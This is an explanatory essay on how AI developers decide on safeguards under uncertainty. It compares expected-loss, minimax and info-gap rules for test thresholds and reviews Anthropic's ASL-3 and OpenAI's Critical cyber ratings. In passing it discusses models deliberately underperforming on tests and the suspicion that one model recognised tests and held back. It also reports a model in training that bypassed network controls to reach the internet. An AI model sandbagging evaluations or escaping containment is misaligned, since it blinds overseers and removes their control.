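A developer can rarely wait for a laboratory trial with hundreds of participants, so it often has to decide before it knows whether a model is dangerous. It then risks either burdening a safe model with unnecessary safeguards or releasing a dangerous model without them. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose between these risks.

### Expected loss

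The standard method is to multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected loss of a choice = sum over all outcomes of (probability × cost)

Leonard Savage gave the best-known justification for this method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were making this calculation.

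Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a missed danger costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. These numbers are invented. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and adding safeguards has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the developer should add them. The two choices are equally good when the chance of danger is:

5 / (100 + 5) ≈ 4.8%

Under these assumptions, the developer should add safeguards even to a model that is probably safe, unless it can show that the chance of danger is below about 5%. This is the reasoning behind policies that require safeguards when a company "cannot rule out" a capability. It also explains why METR's complaint about the Opus 4.6 survey was so damaging. The survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance, and the developer should add safeguards at 45% but not at 1%.

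The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities or the costs. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. They also describe robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures, but its value for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Four rules and three kinds of elicitation

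A developer may also not know how far its tests understate the model's capabilities. The earlier example of a four-test gate, in which a dangerous model is one point above the trigger and a safe one is one point below, can show how much this matters.

The table gives the expected loss per model, using the costs above, a 10% chance of danger and independent random errors. In the rule with a safety margin, the developer lowers the trigger for the average from 0 to −1. The last row is for a developer that ignores the tests and adds safeguards to every model.

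| Rule | Elicitation complete | Every test short by 1.5 | Three tests short by 4, one complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.30 | 6.94 | 2.30 or 9.99, depending on the test chosen |
| Average of four | 0.33 | 8.41 | 10.00 |
| Any-crossing over four | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Average of four, safety margin of 1 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 9.77 |
| Safeguards for every model | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

For example, when every test is short by 1.5, the any-crossing rule misses 22.9% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 2.5% of safe ones:

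0.1 × 0.229 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.025 × 5 = 2.40

The safety margin works best against this shared shortfall. Lowering the trigger by 1 makes up for most of the missing 1.5 points, and averaging still removes much of the random error.

A margin on the average score fails when a model underperforms much more on some tests than on others. If a model refuses nearly everything on three of four tests, its average falls by 3 points, far more than the margin allows for. Under the any-crossing rule, a score above the threshold on the fourth test can still stop it. The developer could widen the margin to 3 points, but would then put safeguards on practically every safe model whenever elicitation was complete.

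To choose a rule by expected loss, the developer has to estimate how likely each kind of elicitation is. If it assigns 80% to complete elicitation, 15% to the shared shortfall and 5% to the uneven one, the plain average has the lowest expected loss, at 2.03, compared with 2.28 for the any-crossing rule and 2.53 for the average with a margin. If all three are equally likely, the any-crossing rule has the lowest expected loss, at 2.31, compared with 4.54 for the average with a margin and 6.25 for the plain average.

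### Preparing for the worst case

Abraham Wald, the statistician who wrote *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), studied a criterion that does not need probabilities. Under minimax loss, the developer compares the options by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome costs least:

choose the option with the smallest value of (largest loss in any state of the world)

Savage's 1951 article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* developed a different version, minimax regret. Regret is the amount by which an option turns out worse than the best one available in the same circumstances:

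regret = loss from the option − loss from the best option in that state

The developer then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Both criteria favour the any-crossing rule here.

| Rule | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.99 | 7.69 |
| Average of four | 10.00 | 7.71 |
| Any-crossing over four | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Average of four, safety margin of 1 | 9.77 | 7.48 |
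| Safeguards for every model | 4.50 | 4.17 |

The any-crossing rule's regret of 1.92 comes from its false alarms when elicitation is complete, a case where a plain average would have done better.

Minimax loss can be too pessimistic. If the developer also drops the table's assumption of a 10% chance of danger, the worst case for the any-crossing rule is a dangerous model with the shared shortfall, which has an expected cost of 22.9. Applying safeguards to every model never costs more than 5, so the developer would do that and have no reason to run any tests. Savage objected that the criterion can lead people to disregard any amount of relevant evidence.

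In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a stranger flaw in minimax regret, which is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. If the developer could choose only between one test and the plain average, the average would have the smaller maximum regret (1.47 against 1.97). When the any-crossing rule is also available, one test ranks narrowly ahead of the average, although neither has changed.

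Yakov Ben-Haim's *Information-Gap Decision Theory* (2001) starts from a best guess instead of a worst case. The developer sets the largest loss it can tolerate and finds how wrong its guess can be before an option exceeds that limit:

robustness = largest error for which the loss always stays within the limit

Suppose the developer guesses that elicitation is complete and will tolerate a loss of up to 4.5, which is the loss from applying safeguards to every model. With a single test, the loss stays within that limit as long as the elicitation shortfall shared across tests is no more than 0.84. The largest tolerable shortfall is 0.94 for the plain average, 1.91 for the any-crossing rule, and 1.94 for the average with a margin.

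Critics of the method, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that it covers only errors near the guess, and the guess itself may be badly wrong. The result also depends on the kind of error the developer considers. The last two rules look equally robust here because the calculation includes only shared shortfalls, but an uneven shortfall separates them by more than 7 points.

### How the ranking changes

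The any-crossing rule does best partly because a missed danger counts as a loss of 100. If that loss were 20, the developer would lose up to 2.25 per model by using the rule, more than the 2.00 lost by releasing every model without safeguards. If it were 1,000, the developer would lose 23 by using the rule under the shared shortfall, and would do much better to put safeguards on every model.

The ranking also depends on the random errors being independent. If their correlation were 0.6, most of the plain average's advantage over the any-crossing rule would disappear when elicitation is complete. The average's loss would rise from 0.33 to 1.68, while the any-crossing rule's would fall from 2.25 to 1.87 because correlated errors cause fewer false alarms. But under the shared shortfall, the any-crossing rule's loss would be 4.44, barely less than the loss from applying safeguards to every model,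 while the average with a margin would have a loss of 2.91. Under the uneven shortfall, the any-crossing rule would still be far ahead.

A developer choosing between a margin and an any-crossing rule therefore needs to know whether to expect a shared shortfall or an uneven one. With the original loss values and independent errors, the any-crossing rule has the lower expected loss when an uneven shortfall is more than about one-ninth as likely as a shared one. Refusals can produce uneven shortfalls, as in OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss, where one score in four fell sharply. Small token budgets and deliberate underperformance are more likely to lower every score in a set of similar tests.

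### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to cover three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- limits of the assessment itself, such as weak elicitation
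- safeguards that turn out not to work, for example because users get round them or switch them off

The code does not fix the size of the margin, so a company has to justify its own. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with computing budgets suggest how a company might justify a margin for elicitation. A larger budget raised the most capable models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, so testers who had used only the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold margin. Companies have no comparable measurement for a model that deliberately underperforms, and a margin on an average gives little protection if the model underperforms on only some of the tests.

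Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks often leave out safety margins. They also found that some companies stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others bring in the next set of safeguards. An outsider who knows that a model has crossed a threshold therefore may not know how cautious the company has been.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic was the first to use "cannot rule out" as the trigger for a major set of safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to guard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Its policy required it to treat a model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

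No earlier Anthropic model had needed safeguards this strict. The company cited steady improvement in the relevant knowledge and skills, an uplift trial in which people planned better with the model's help, and the findings of expert red-teamers. It added filters that check conversations in real time for help with such weapons, and it strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. Because the filters cover only a narrow range of subjects, most users would hardly notice a false alarm, which makes caution easier to justify.

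### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for High anyway. By December 2025, OpenAI was also planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI applied that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex based on the three cyber tests.

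Since then, OpenAI has used several layers of safeguards. It trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that look for misuse, and searches past activity for attackers to block. The company has strengthened these safeguards with each launch, so the precautionary rating has also let it practice protecting its models before the risks grow.

### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 1 September 2026

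The stakes were higher with Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. Help Net Security stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

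OpenAI acted on the finding at once. It moved testing of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted its weights more strongly. It monitored every use in which Astra could take actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

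By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. During the test built from recent vulnerabilities, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack. In sessions led by experts, it took over a computer just by having a hardened browser open a file, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

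OpenAI took the precaution 25 days before the verdict, which confirmed that it was needed. If the company had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those days under weaker controls. But one correct precaution is not evidence that OpenAI's judgement is reliable, and outsiders had to trust the company on both the rating and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### When every new model crosses the line

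The Critical rating soon stopped being exceptional. In October, OpenAI gave it to GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that it sells for tasks such as entering invoices, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In November, it gave the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as well. When every new model crosses the threshold, the rating no longer helps OpenAI tell them apart, so the company mainly has to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

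The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi compares in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show that uncertainty about the models remains. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That would explain the pattern, but it is a guess. He doubts that the model is Critical in biology but isn't confident that it is not. Averaging these results would suggest that little had changed, whereas a "cannot rule out" standard would require the developer to explain Sequitur's result before setting it aside.

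### The cost of caution

The example treats a false alarm as one-twentieth as bad as a missed danger. A false alarm at a cyber gate may be worse than that, because the safeguards also hinder defenders. When OpenAI limited Astra's cyber functions, it acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI tightened the limits further with GPT-6.2 and concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

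Safeguards can also burden people whose work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might interrupt such work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. These burdens arise even when the rating is correct, and the loss table leaves them out because it assigns zero loss to a dangerous model with safeguards.

Gekker and colleagues warn that if a test is too strict, people may over time stop trusting it and then ignore it when a real danger appears. A developer that uses an any-crossing rule would have to take this seriously, because the rule raises false alarms on half of all safe models in the example with complete elicitation.

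Stopping development sets a company back more than restricting a product does. In September 2026, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI says the halt hurt it competitively. The halt was prompted by an incident rather than a test score, but a capability gate applied during development could do the same kind of harm.

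A company that bears this burden alone has a reason to set its thresholds higher. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a headline measure of general ability alongside other tests. It might help companies slow down together, but like an index, it could fail to flag a model trained specifically for hacking.

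### Staged release

A developer can reduce the harm from a missed danger by releasing a model to a few people first. Suppose a limited release cuts that harm from 100 to 10. Extra safeguards then become worthwhile when the chance of danger reaches 5 / (10 + 5), or 33%, instead of 4.8%. The developer could release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous to the small group without extra safeguards, but would need them to release it to everyone.

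OpenAI widened access to Astra in stages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before more employees could work with the model as a coding agent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first outside users, on 3 September, were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for trusted access, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a smaller group.

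Each stage of a release is a useful test only if it lasts long enough for problems to appear, and a few days may not be enough. Vetted users may also never attempt what a criminal would. Staging still limits how many people can misuse the model in the meantime, and unless the weights are open, the developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

Internal use has its own risks, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, even though employees usually get the most advanced models first.

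### When one more test is worth the delay

Another test is worth running if it reduces the expected loss by more than the delay costs:

value of a test = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − cost of the delay

In the example, a developer without tests would add safeguards to every model and lose 4.50 on average. With one fully elicited test, it would lose 2.30. The test is worth running if the delay adds a loss of less than 2.20, which is a little under half the loss from a false alarm.

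A test is useful only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the chance of danger is 30%. A score below the trigger would lower it to 7.5%, which is still above the 4.8% line, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the score. At these costs, a single test of this quality can change the decision only if the chance of danger starts between about 1% and 21%. Above that range, the developer needs a better test or several independent ones to justify leaving the safeguards off.

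Once a developer has one test, the value of adding more depends on how correlated their errors are. If elicitation is complete, going from one test to the average of four saves 1.97 when the errors are independent, but only 0.62 when their correlation is 0.6. Improving elicitation may be a better use of the time. If there is a 20% chance that every test is short by 1.5, a developer that relies on the plain average would save 0.2 × (8.41 − 0.33), or about 1.6, by removing the shortfall. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise against relying on either one excellent test or many poor ones, because these rarely settle a question.

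The developer can sometimes release the model with safeguards while it continues testing, then remove the safeguards if the results are reassuring. The safeguards may prove unnecessary, but the developer does not have to give up the launch to do more testing. This works only if the safeguards are strong enough for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

A company that does this calculation with only its own costs will tend to test too little, because it bears the cost of delay while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger cost the company 20 instead of 100, the company would add safeguards only when the chance of danger was above 20%, and the first test would be worth 0.97 to it instead of 2.20. If the delay cost 1.5, the company would skip that test, even though it would be worth running once the harm to the public was counted.
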